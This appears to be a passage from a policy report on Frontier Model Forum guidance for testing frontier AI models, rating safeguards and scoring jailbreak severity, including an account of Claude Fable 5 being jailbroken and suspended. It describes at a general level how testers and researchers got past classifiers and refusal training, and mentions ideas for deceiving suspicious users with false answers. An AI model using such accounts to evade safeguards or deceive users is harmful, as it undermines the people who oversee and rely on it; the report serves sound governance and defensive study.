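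The Forum's condition that the model be far from a threshold should stop this by the fourth or fifth release. But real companies have no such scale. They have benchmark scores, and they must estimate the distance to the threshold partly from what they learned about older models. Benchmarks also saturate, so two models with nearly perfect scores look alike even if one is much more capable. The Forum warns about saturation and notes that near a threshold, a small gain in score can reflect meaningful progress towards it. But it refers only to "previously evaluated models" and doesn't require the older model to have had a full assessment, so the older model could itself have passed by comparison.

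A moving baseline allows the same drift, or risk creep, across the industry. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which kind of baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would not let a developer justify publishing a model's weights by comparing the model with its previous open-weight model.

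A company can prevent the drift between its own releases by comparing each new model with the last one it fully assessed. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card* (August 2025) describes such a rule. A new model needed comprehensive tests if it had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last comprehensively assessed one, a measure that reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements also triggered the tests. If every release doubles effective compute, each has only twice as much as the one before, but the second release after a full assessment has four times as much as the assessed model and so needs the tests.

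Anthropic later replaced the fourfold trigger with a schedule of risk reports every three to six months. According to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, Anthropic announced the new schedule but did not mention dropping the trigger. A schedule can also stop small gains from accumulating untested, if each report includes new tests of the current model.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models, sets a stricter rule. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe" only if the model it is compared with has completed a full risk assessment or was on the market before the chapter appeared. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the older model's, apart from negligible error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. If the older model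 loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another or carry out the work it skipped.

Companies use relative reasoning even for major releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a finding that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Anthropic similarly compared Opus 4.8 with Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Comparing a new model with a stronger one is safer than comparing it with a weaker predecessor, because there is no gain in capability that could accumulate over successive releases. But a model that is not more capable overall can still be better at one dangerous skill. Anthropic reduced that risk for Opus 4.8 by also testing its capabilities in chemical and biological weapons and in AI research.

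### Outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes three jobs that outside assessors can do. They can confirm a developer's assessment by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or checking that its conclusions follow from the evidence. They can test the model with their own methods, including attacks on its safeguards. Or they can lend the developer expertise it lacks. This last job is useful but isn't a check on the developer, since a virologist who helps write the developer's tests is doing part of the developer's own assessment.

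The Forum doesn't define "third party". Its examples include METR and Apollo Research, but the Forum also allows "internal assessors who are sufficiently independent" to carry out open-ended assessments. A company could therefore use its own employees for work that the Forum classes as third-party assessment. The Forum asks for independent judgement but sets no rules on ownership or payment.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a separate organisation, the AI Evaluator Forum, is much more specific. Its more than 100 signatories want assessors to have full editorial control. They would exclude any assessor that is owned or governed by a frontier company, does other significant business with one, or accepts payment that depends on its findings. These conditions would rule out company employees.

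The Forum recommends giving outside assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. What assessors need depends on the task. Someone repeating a test may need a nearly identical model and the exact prompts, while someone attacking the safeguards needs a model with those safeguards in place. For open-ended tests, the Forum thinks a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough, and that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". Four months earlier, it had recommended such versions for companies' own tests, reasoning that safety training masks capabilities. Safety training masks them in outside tests too. Security concerns may justify giving outsiders less access, but their failure to find a dangerous capability is then weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

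The EU code goes further by requiring companies to give external evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safeguards. It also treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests, several times as long as the Forum expects a relative assessment to take.

The Forum lets developers decide when to bring in outside evaluators. It considers them particularly valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, or when a safeguard is new. Reviews of methods work best early, while testers can still change the design, but open-ended tests can be run on a model that is already public. The EU code, by contrast, requires external evaluation unless the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, or the model is "similarly safe". The second exception makes relative assessments more consequential, because a company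 that wrongly judges a model to be similar also skips the outside test that might have revealed the mistake.

The Forum excluded auditing from its report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety claims, using deep and secure access to confidential information, and grades it on four levels of assurance. The paper concludes that even the best current third-party assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries. The Forum planned a further publication to match its three jobs to established testing terms, but none had appeared on its publications list by the end of July 2026.

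### Languages other than English

The Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) extends its account of testing to languages other than English. Most tests for these risks are in English, although attackers use other languages and some technical knowledge is available mainly in those languages. An English-only test may therefore understate what a model can do. It may also overstate how well the safeguards work, since a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in a language that its safety training barely covered.

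Testing a model in other languages takes more than translating the questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise that translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages to test safeguards against several kinds of harm. Automated graders' judgments differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all Japanese and Telugu. The Forum wants companies to validate automated graders separately for each language, have native speakers attempt the attacks, and report results for each language instead of one average.

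It also calls for a separate uplift baseline in each language. Suppose that 20% of novices complete a task with English web search and 30% with a model, an uplift of 10 percentage points. In a language with little technical material online, 5% might succeed with web search and 28% with the model. Slightly fewer novices succeed with the model in that language than in English, but the uplift is 23 points.

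No company can test a model in depth in all of the world's 7,000-plus languages, so the Forum proposes tiers, with full tests for a set of high-priority languages, basic tests for others, and a minimum safety check for languages with few resources. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages, because an attacker can choose any language. The brief doesn't name the priority languages or say how many there should be. It uses "should" more freely than the 2024 taxonomies, and a company that had read it would struggle to defend testing a model only in English if it sells that model worldwide.

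### "We evaluated the model before deployment"

A company could publish this sentence after doing any of the following, and each practice has some support in the Forum's texts.

| What the company did | Support in the Forum's texts | What a checker would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ran benchmarks for a few days and found small gains over the last model | Relative assessment | Which model last had a full assessment, and how much capability has grown since |
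| Showed that the model fails at one necessary step of an attack | Bottleneck assessment | Why specialists chose that step, and whether another tool could supply it |
| Relied on a trial in which novices used an older model, and ran only benchmarks on the new one | Periodic simulations applied to representative models | How the two models differ |
| Tried to jailbreak the finished product | Safeguard evaluation | What the model can do without its safeguards |
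| Tested a version from late in training | A technique that some developers are exploring, which the Forum calls unreliable so far | What the later training changed |
| Gave trusted partners the model while detailed tests continued | Limited deployment in parallel with testing | The dates of the tests and of each stage of release |
| Had employees from another team test it | "Sufficiently independent" internal assessors | Whom they report to, and whether they could publish a bad result |
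| Tested it only in English | The earlier texts, which set no language requirement | Which languages its users speak, and how the safeguards perform in them |

The sentence would be true even if the company had ignored the results, because the Forum uses "evaluation" to mean only the test. A company that wrote "We assessed whether the model had reached our thresholds" would be claiming more. A company that didn't test a small model because it expected weak performance could not honestly write either sentence, although the Forum would accept its reasons for skipping the assessment.

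"Before deployment" is just as loose. The Forum allows early access for trusted partners and controlled experiments with users while in-house tests continue, if early signs suggest minimal risk. It calls these limited deployments, so by its own usage the model is already deployed. A company that counts only the public launch as deployment could still claim to have finished testing beforehand. The Forum also recognises that some dangers arise before any deployment. A model that acts autonomously could do damage inside the company, and thieves could steal a model's weights during training.

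A checker could do far more with a statement like this invented one: "From 2 to 27 March, before anyone outside the company had access, our biology team and two outside laboratories tested a version without refusals in six languages. Novices using it completed 24% of the tasks, against 20% with web search, and our limit was a 10-point difference." The checker could challenge the limit, the baseline or the choice of languages, but would still want to know how many people took part and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

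Companies' published reports supply such details unevenly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with a reporting standard called STREAM, and found that each contained useful details that the others lacked. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for its approach to evaluating content safety. Some secrecy is legitimate in biology, because a detailed account of a test can help an attacker, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* would reserve some findings for trusted experts or keep them private. But dates, sample sizes and the name of the comparison model would seldom help anyone make a weapon.

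## What the Forum counts as a safeguard, and how it rates a failed one

Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, a company can keep its Seoul promise only if its safeguards are adequate. In its June 2025 report on mitigations, a term it uses interchangeably with safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum defined them as protective measures "with the goal of reducing the risk" of severe harm. This definition covers any protective measure with that goal, whether or not it works. A filter that is easy to bypass still counts, so a company that says it has safeguards in place has told the public very little about whether they are adequate.

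### Five kinds of safeguard

The Forum sorted safeguards into five kinds. A month later, its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) applied the same five to biology and marked the techniques that appear in members' safety frameworks.

| Kind | What the developer does | Example in biology | A known weakness | In members' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, or removes it after training | Filters pathogen-engineering protocols out of the training data | Vaccine research needs much of the same knowledge | Data filtering and unlearning, in some |
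| Behavioural alignment | Trains the model to refuse | Teaches it to decline requests for help in acquiring a pathogen | The knowledge remains, and a jailbreak can bring it out | Refusal training, in all |
| Detection and intervention | Monitors requests and answers, and steps in | Blocks an answer that contains a key step in making a weapon | False alarms block legitimate science | Automated monitoring, in all |
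| Access control | Limits who can use the model, and for what | Opens a new model to verified researchers first | Monitoring gets harder as access widens | Staged release and blocking of sanctioned countries, in some |
| Ecosystem support | Helps others to defend themselves | Shares intelligence with firms that screen orders for synthetic DNA | The developer can't make those firms act | Not marked |

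Capability limitation and behavioural alignment both change the model itself. Capability limitation includes filtering the training data so that, if the filtering succeeds, the model never learns the dangerous information. Refusal training, a form of behavioural alignment, leaves that knowledge in place but trains the model not to provide it. Developers train the model on examples of good refusals, then reward it for answers preferred by human raters or by another AI applying written principles.

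Detection systems run alongside the model. In the simplest version, a second language model checks whether a request or an answer is harmful. A purpose-built classifier takes longer to develop but runs faster, and can stop an answer while the main model is still writing it. A probe uses even less computation. It reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, and can sometimes reveal a problem when the words look innocent. However, developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new model. Depending on how serious an alarm looks, the developer may block the answer, have a person review it or, in severe cases, report it to the police.

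Refusal training and automated monitoring were the only techniques that every member's framework named in July 2025. Outsiders can use them as a rough test, since a company that used neither would be far out of line with the Forum's members. But a developer that publishes its model's weights can't monitor how other people use the model on their own computers. The Forum accepts that such developers may use different measures, but it doesn't specify which ones would make up for the lack of monitoring.

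The Forum observes in its taxonomy that an outright refusal may push an attacker towards less visible methods, so monitoring could replace refusals as well as supplement them. Its definition of a safeguard covers both responses. Suppose someone asks a model a series of increasingly suspicious questions about a toxin. One company might refuse at the third question and learn nothing more about the person, while another might let its model answer ten questions and then alert the authorities.

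Some experimental ideas in the taxonomy involve deceiving the user. A developer could train a model on false instructions for making a weapon, or secretly give a suspicious user slower, worse answers. The Forum warns that both could mislead honest researchers.

Its main advice is to use several layers whose failures are "uncorrelated", meaning that an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. In an invented example, refusal training fails on 10% of harmful requests and a filter misses 5%. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of harmful requests (0.10 × 0.05) get through both. But if wording that gets past the model also tends to get past the filter, the filter might miss 40% of the requests the model fails to refuse. Then 4% (0.10 × 0.40) get through both, eight times as many.

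Even against the better of these two systems, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The company therefore also needs to notice repeated attempts and close the account. Some members' frameworks include abuse monitoring for this purpose.

### What would make safeguards adequate

Neither document specifies how much safeguards must reduce risk. In June the Forum listed "target levels of residual risk" among the things that vary between developers. In July it said it was critical to verify that safeguards reduce risks "to acceptable levels". But it declined to name an ideal combination of safeguards, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks. It also left jailbreak prevention outside the taxonomy's scope. This is a large gap in a document about misuse, since a jailbreak is the obvious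 way to misuse a model that normally refuses harmful requests.

The June report is more helpful on how a company could argue that its safeguards are adequate. The company tests each safeguard alone to find any weak ones, then tests them together, because safeguards that work separately can fail in combination. Its own staff know the system best but may share the company's blind spots, so it can also bring in specialist firms, academics and members of the public, who earn a bounty for each flaw they find. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, for example by sharing the model's weights or raising usage limits. If the safeguards withstand those testers, they will probably withstand weaker attackers.

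The company can then estimate the remaining risk by combining the effort needed to defeat the safeguards with experts' estimates of who would try and for how long. For example, experts might expect 50 people a year to seek a model's help with a biological weapon, of whom 40 would give up within a day and 10 would persist for a month. If testers need two weeks to defeat the safeguards, the safeguards stop the 40 but not the 10, leaving a fifth of the attempts. The result depends most on how many people would persist. If only 2 of the 50 would, the remaining share falls to 4%. The Forum leaves it to the developer to decide whether ten such attempts a year, or two, are tolerable.

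A few developers have begun to write down their whole argument for why their safeguards are adequate. The Forum's example is Anthropic's report on the safeguards for Claude 4, which explains their design, why the company considered the remaining risk low enough, and what it must keep doing for that to remain true. This suggests that "adequate" means a company can make and maintain a convincing case for its safeguards. The Forum does not specify whom the company has to convince.

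A list of techniques can hide large differences in how well they work. FAR.AI, a safety research group, ran the same attacks under the same conditions against four frontier models and published the results in July 2026 as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest. If all four developers used refusal training and filters, the Forum's tables would show no difference between them.

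Finding no jailbreaks in testing is impressive, but a standard requiring that none exist would be impossible to meet. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that every model is vulnerable in principle because training can only approximate the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. In January 2026, Anthropic reported more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different requests. Testers still found narrower ones. A workable interpretation of "adequate" therefore has to distinguish minor failures from grave ones. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed over this distinction, at a time when the industry had no shared scale for rating severity.

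### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a restricted version of Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities. Its main cyber safeguards were classifiers designed to sort requests into four categories. They block prohibited uses such as ransomware. They also block penetration testing and exploit development, which security professionals do every day, until Anthropic has a better way to limit access to trusted users. They allow many lower-risk requests, such as searches for flaws that other tools can already find, and are meant to allow debugging, patching and other ordinary defensive work. In practice, the classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

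The model could still be jailbroken despite the margin. Anthropic reported in the model card that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days.

According to CNAS, US officials received reports within days of Fable 5's release that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not promptly patch the flaw and take Fable 5 offline, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using it, including those living in the United States. Anthropic cut off all public access, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export-control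 powers to restrict an AI model.

Fable 5 was still offline on 26 June. The government lifted the controls around the start of July, as Quartz (2026) reported, and Anthropic made the model available again worldwide.

Amazon's exact role is uncertain. It is a member of the Forum, and CNAS names Amazon researchers among those who reportedly broke the safeguards. But CNAS does not identify the person or company that told the government, and the administration attributed the report only to a "highly credible trusted partner".

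The two sides also described the problem in terms that had little in common. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and complained that the government had offered only "verbal evidence". Its objections concerned the number of tasks the technique worked on and the quality of the proof, while the government's phrase concerned the reliability of the source. Neither side described how much dangerous help an attacker would have gained. A technique that works on only one task is still serious if that task is shutting down a power station, and a very reliable source can report a trivial flaw.

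Anthropic concluded that the industry had no consistent way to assess or respond to jailbreaks. It described two remedies in Quartz: a shared scoring system it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and earlier access for designated government partners to significantly more capable models.

### Anthropic's draft scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the scoring system as Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

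| Axis | What the assessor judges | How the scoring works |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | 4, the top score, for expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | 0 if it works on only a single vulnerability |
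| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | Higher when the model does more of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Full score if it is public, 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines which of five levels applies: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

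If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however famous or easy to use it is. Otherwise, assessors may raise the level calculated from the sum, for example because the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous in combination with another, but they may not lower it. A company that wants a lower level can therefore dispute only the scores.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a standard attack on databases, is CJS-0 because it is drawn from common tutorials.

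Adding scores may look crude for a scale whose levels grow by multiples, but the two fit together. Imagine that every point on an axis stands for a tripling. A score of *s* then represents a factor of 3ˢ, and adding the scores *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* multiplies the factors:

3ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 3ᶜ × 3ᵈ = 3ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁺ᵈ

That is a reasonable rough picture of risk. It multiplies the help each attacker gets by the number of tasks, the ease of use and the availability of the technique. Anthropic doesn't give this formula, but it calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". The scale needs a special rule for zero because a score of 0 represents a factor of 3⁰, or 1, which leaves the product unchanged instead of reducing it to zero. Without the rule, a well-known technique that works everywhere but gives attackers nothing useful could still get a high total.

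The draft would have changed the argument over Fable 5 but not ended it. Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow, so it would have scored low for breadth. If the researchers had kept the technique private, it would also have scored low for discoverability. Its level would then have depended mainly on capability gain and ease of weaponization, so both sides would have had to discuss those two axes. But no axis measures the strength of the evidence, and an assessor with only a verbal account would have been guessing at all four scores.

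Anthropic's capability axis is also hard to reconcile with the Forum's cyber threshold for significant help to non-experts, because a jailbreak that helps only novices scores lower on the axis than one that speeds up experts. A company could therefore rate a jailbreak below the top level for capability gain even if that jailbreak had unlocked the capability that made the safeguard necessary.

A severity scale is also limited because it measures how badly a safeguard failed, not whether the developer restricted the right things. What counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer has chosen to restrict. Scams that involve no malware fall outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, so a prompt that makes the model write one is not a cyber jailbreak. A company that restricts less will have fewer jailbreaks to rate, and a company whose model has no safeguards will have none.

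### The same output at level zero

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in a logging tool that a vast number of Java programs use. It imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw at different times. Two versions are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then. In these versions, the jailbreak rates as more severe because it gives an attacker something new and valuable.

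In the third version, someone jailbreaks a present-day model, which finds the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model's output is essentially the same in all three versions, and only the baseline changes.

Log4Shell also shows why assessors need to be able to raise a level. A technique that could find only this flaw would score 0 for breadth, even in 2021, but a single unknown flaw in software that runs almost everywhere can cause enormous damage. Anthropic therefore lists a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software as a reason to go above the calculated level.

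A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix first. An engineer who spends a week stopping a model from finding Log4Shell has protected nobody, because attackers can use a free scanner. But a moving baseline also means each rating needs a date. A jailbreak rated CJS-3 in March might be rated CJS-1 by September if ordinary tools can do the same thing by then, or a level above CJS-3 if someone has posted the technique online and raised its discoverability score.

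As with thresholds, a moving baseline lets one careless company change the results for everyone. Anthropic counts "comparable publicly deployed resources" among the tools that attackers already have. If that includes another company's weakly guarded model, jailbreaks in every equally capable model would be rated less severe. The lower rating accurately reflects the attacker's options, since he would use the weakly guarded model instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* similarly says that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on its weakest frontier models. But if the rating were used to judge whether one company's safeguards are adequate, it would reward that company for its competitors' failures.

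### How much of the draft survived in Version 1.0

The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* announced Version 1.0 of the framework in November 2026. The framework's scale has four categories, which correspond closely to Anthropic's axes. Hayum had also proposed four axes in June, shortly before Anthropic published its draft.

| Question | Anthropic, July | The Forum, November | CNAS, June |
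|---|---|---|---|
| How much does an attacker gain? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| On how many tasks? | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope | Universality |
| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Partly under diffusion |
| How easily can people get it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Does it work in long conversations and autonomous tasks? | No separate axis | No separate category | Depth |

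The Forum kept all four of Anthropic's axes in the same order but renamed three of them. Anthropic's axes cover what a jailbreak gives an attacker and how quickly it can become a real-world problem, and the Forum follows the same logic, sorting jailbreaks by the capabilities they unlock and how readily people can use those capabilities. Neither Anthropic nor the Forum adopted Hayum's separate axis for depth, although the UK institute's work on Fable 5 had taken hours for single exchanges and days for longer tasks.

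The rest of the comparison is less certain. The Forum describes its method as a tiered assessment that combines scores across the categories, but its announcement does not define the tiers or explain how the scores are combined. It is also unclear from the announcement whether Version 1.0 includes Anthropic's five levels, its floor, or its rule for zero capability gain.

The close match also does not prove that one member wrote the Forum's scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were already working with Anthropic on the four axes when Anthropic published them. Executives from these four companies and OpenAI praised Version 1.0 in the announcement. It is more likely that Anthropic published an early version of a joint project than that the other members simply accepted its text.

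Anthropic had described jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting" a model, but the Forum defines them as "reproducible techniques", which could include methods other than prompts but excludes a success that nobody can repeat. This is an improvement. Under the Forum's definition, whoever reported the Fable 5 jailbreak would have had to show that the technique worked more than once, which verbal evidence alone could not have done.

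The purpose also changed. Anthropic wanted a common language for companies and governments to discuss a jailbreak's risks. The Forum mentions policymakers too, but it puts more weight on comparing findings and deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. The Forum does not tie any rating to a response in its announcement of Version 1.0, so officials and a company could agree on a jailbreak's rating and still disagree about whether the jailbreak justified taking a model offline. Hayum had proposed that US agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak, assess it, and match the response to its severity, from a patch to the withdrawal of public access.

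A public scale partly answers an older complaint, made in AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, that developers grade jailbreak reports themselves using opaque rubrics. Publishing the scale removes much of the opacity, but developers can still grade their own failures, and a competitor that graded them instead would take on some legal risk. The Forum is accepting outside comments until 21 December 2026.

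### Testing whether assessors agree

Version 1.0 can settle disputes only if different people rate the same jailbreak similarly. The Forum has not yet shown that they do. It plans to test this on a range of jailbreaks and to check whether the ratings reflect meaningful differences in risk.

Statisticians have standard ways to measure agreement. Several teams independently rate each jailbreak using the same evidence. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which they agree, but that can be misleading when most jailbreaks are minor. In this invented example, two teams sort 100 jailbreaks into serious and not serious.

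| | Team B: serious | Team B: not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A: serious | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Team A: not serious | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The teams agree on 88 of the 100, which sounds good. But each team calls 90% of the jailbreaks not serious, so they would often agree by luck. Chance alone would produce agreement in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of cases. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance, then

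κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low kappa reflects disagreement about which jailbreaks were serious, which is what matters in an emergency. Of the 16 jailbreaks that at least one team called serious, both teams called only 4 serious.

When a scale has more than two levels, the size of a disagreement also matters. Weighted kappa penalises a gap between low and critical more than a gap between low and medium, and Krippendorff's alpha does something similar for any number of assessors. But the usual weights treat every one-level gap alike. If each level is four times as serious as the one below, levels 1 to 4 represent 1, 4, 16 and 64 units of severity, so confusing levels 3 and 4 is an error of 48 units, compared with 3 for levels 1 and 2. The Forum would do better to report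 agreement on the most serious jailbreaks separately, and to include enough of them in the test to give a reliable result.

It should also report agreement on each category. Two assessors can reach the same total for opposite reasons, if one judges the technique powerful but obscure and the other judges it weak but easy to find, and they would then recommend different repairs. Capability gain will probably be the hardest category to rate, since an assessor has to know both what the model produced and what every other tool available that day could have produced.

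If a developer always rates jailbreaks of its own models one level lower than outsiders do, the two sets of ratings will correlate perfectly but never match. The average difference between the ratings would reveal this bias. The test should therefore include assessors from the company whose safeguard failed, from other companies, and from outside the industry. Some of them should work from the kind of incomplete report that officials had in June, because agreement among people with full technical details shows only how well the scale works in the best case.

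A fixed scoring formula can increase agreement by leaving less to judgement. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, uses one. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a worked example of a technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, can be redirected to 2 of 3 subjects, and produces answers with an average fidelity of 80%. 0DIN weights these four shares at 25%, 15%, 30% and 30%, adds them and multiplies the total by 10, for a score of 6.95.

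Two assessors who run the same tests should get almost the same vendor, model and subject counts, so they need to agree only on how to grade fidelity. 0DIN's score is easier to reproduce partly because it leaves out how far the answers take an attacker beyond existing tools, which Anthropic's draft treats as decisive. A technique that extracts Log4Shell from many models could score highly, even though a free scanner would do the same job.

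For this reason the Forum's second test, whether ratings reflect risk, is as important as whether assessors agree. That test requires the Forum to compare the ratings with something outside the scale. For example, it could give security testers jailbreaks with high and low ratings and measure how much time each one saves them on a simulated attack, compared with ordinary tools. If the highly rated jailbreaks saved no more time than the others, the ratings would not reflect risk, even if the assessors agreed on them.

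## How far others treat the Forum's readings as authoritative

Nobody has to follow a Forum document, so its influence depends on whether companies, lawmakers and officials choose to rely on it. This applies to the Forum's thresholds, its account of testing and its scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Even if assessors learned to agree on jailbreak ratings, the ratings would matter only to people who chose to use the scale.

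### Kinds of authority

A reading has binding authority over a company if the company must follow it, for example under a statute or contract. It has persuasive authority if the company follows it because the reasons behind it are good, and customary authority if the company follows it because other companies do.

Developers that follow the Forum's readings for different reasons can look the same from outside. Suppose a developer starts testing its safeguards in ten languages, as the Forum's multilingual brief would encourage. If the brief's reasoning convinced its engineers, they will continue even if every competitor stops. If the company was only keeping up with competitors, it will stop when they do. If a regulator ordered the tests, the company will continue whatever its engineers or competitors think. Common practice is a poor guide to the quality of a reading, because companies that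 copy one another can spread a bad reading as fast as a good one.

The Forum has no power to bind anyone. It could still be the de facto interpreter of the industry's safety promises, meaning that its readings settle in practice what the promises require. That would be true of a particular term if four conditions held:

1. A commitment contains an unclear term.
2. The Forum gives the term a meaning.
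3. Others act on that meaning.
4. No one with more authority has given the term a different meaning.

The Seoul commitments contain many unclear terms. The Forum has interpreted some, for instance by specifying whom a model must help before it crosses the biosafety threshold. It has left others open, such as how much a safeguard must reduce risk. Evidence from outside the Forum is needed to show whether anyone acts on its interpretations or has overruled them.

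Similar wording in a member's framework and a Forum document is weak evidence that the member treats the Forum as an authority. The Forum wrote its thresholds by comparing its members' frameworks, so it may have taken the wording from the member. Stronger evidence would be a company changing its definition after the Forum published one, or citing a Forum document by name in its framework as the authority for a definition.

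### California's "industry-consensus best practices"

A law could make a Forum reading binding, and California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, comes closest to doing so. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies mainly to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten matters, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

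The Act doesn't define industry-consensus best practices. A Forum document could reasonably count, because the legislature's own findings describe safety frameworks as "an industry best practice" that "the major artificial intelligence developers" had established. If the major developers' habits were enough to establish a best practice, a text that six of them produced together might be enough too. The Forum had already written in April 2025 that twelve published frameworks demonstrated "a growing industry consensus". But six firms are only part of the industry, and a consensus that the Forum itself calls "preliminary" or "emerging" has arguably not formed yet.

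Winning that argument would gain the Forum little, because a developer only has to describe its approach. A company could cover the topic by writing that it reads the Forum's briefs every year and rejects most of them. Another provision encourages, but expressly doesn't require, developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices.

A Forum reading can become binding in California if a developer writes it into its own framework, because the Act requires companies to comply with their frameworks. For example, a company that included the Forum's biosafety threshold in its framework would have to comply with it. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, with civil penalties that the attorney general enforces, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

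But that prohibition exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a vague reading makes the exemption easy to use. The Forum has not set a numerical threshold for "meaningfully", so two companies whose models each save a novice a third of the usual time could report opposite results and both be acting reasonably.

The developer first decides what counts as an industry-consensus best practice by choosing what to mention. The attorney general may then challenge that decision, and a court would make the final ruling. According to CalMatters' digest, an earlier version of the bill would have required large developers, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they had substantially complied with their own protocols. An auditor could hardly have done that without interpreting the protocols. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

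California officials could still narrow the phrase's meaning. One of the early choices facing the state is how detailed companies' frameworks should be, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice.

Elsewhere, the Act does let some outside documents become binding. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting safety incidents if its standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that opts to follow the designated document satisfies the state's reporting rules by meeting its standards, and violates state law if it fails to meet them. The Forum's May 2026 brief on incident reporting cannot be designated because it is not a federal document.

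### New York, Europe and a possible federal law

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed required developers to have "reasonable" safety protocols and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under that version, a company accused of acting unreasonably could have pointed to the Forum's briefs as evidence of what careful developers do.

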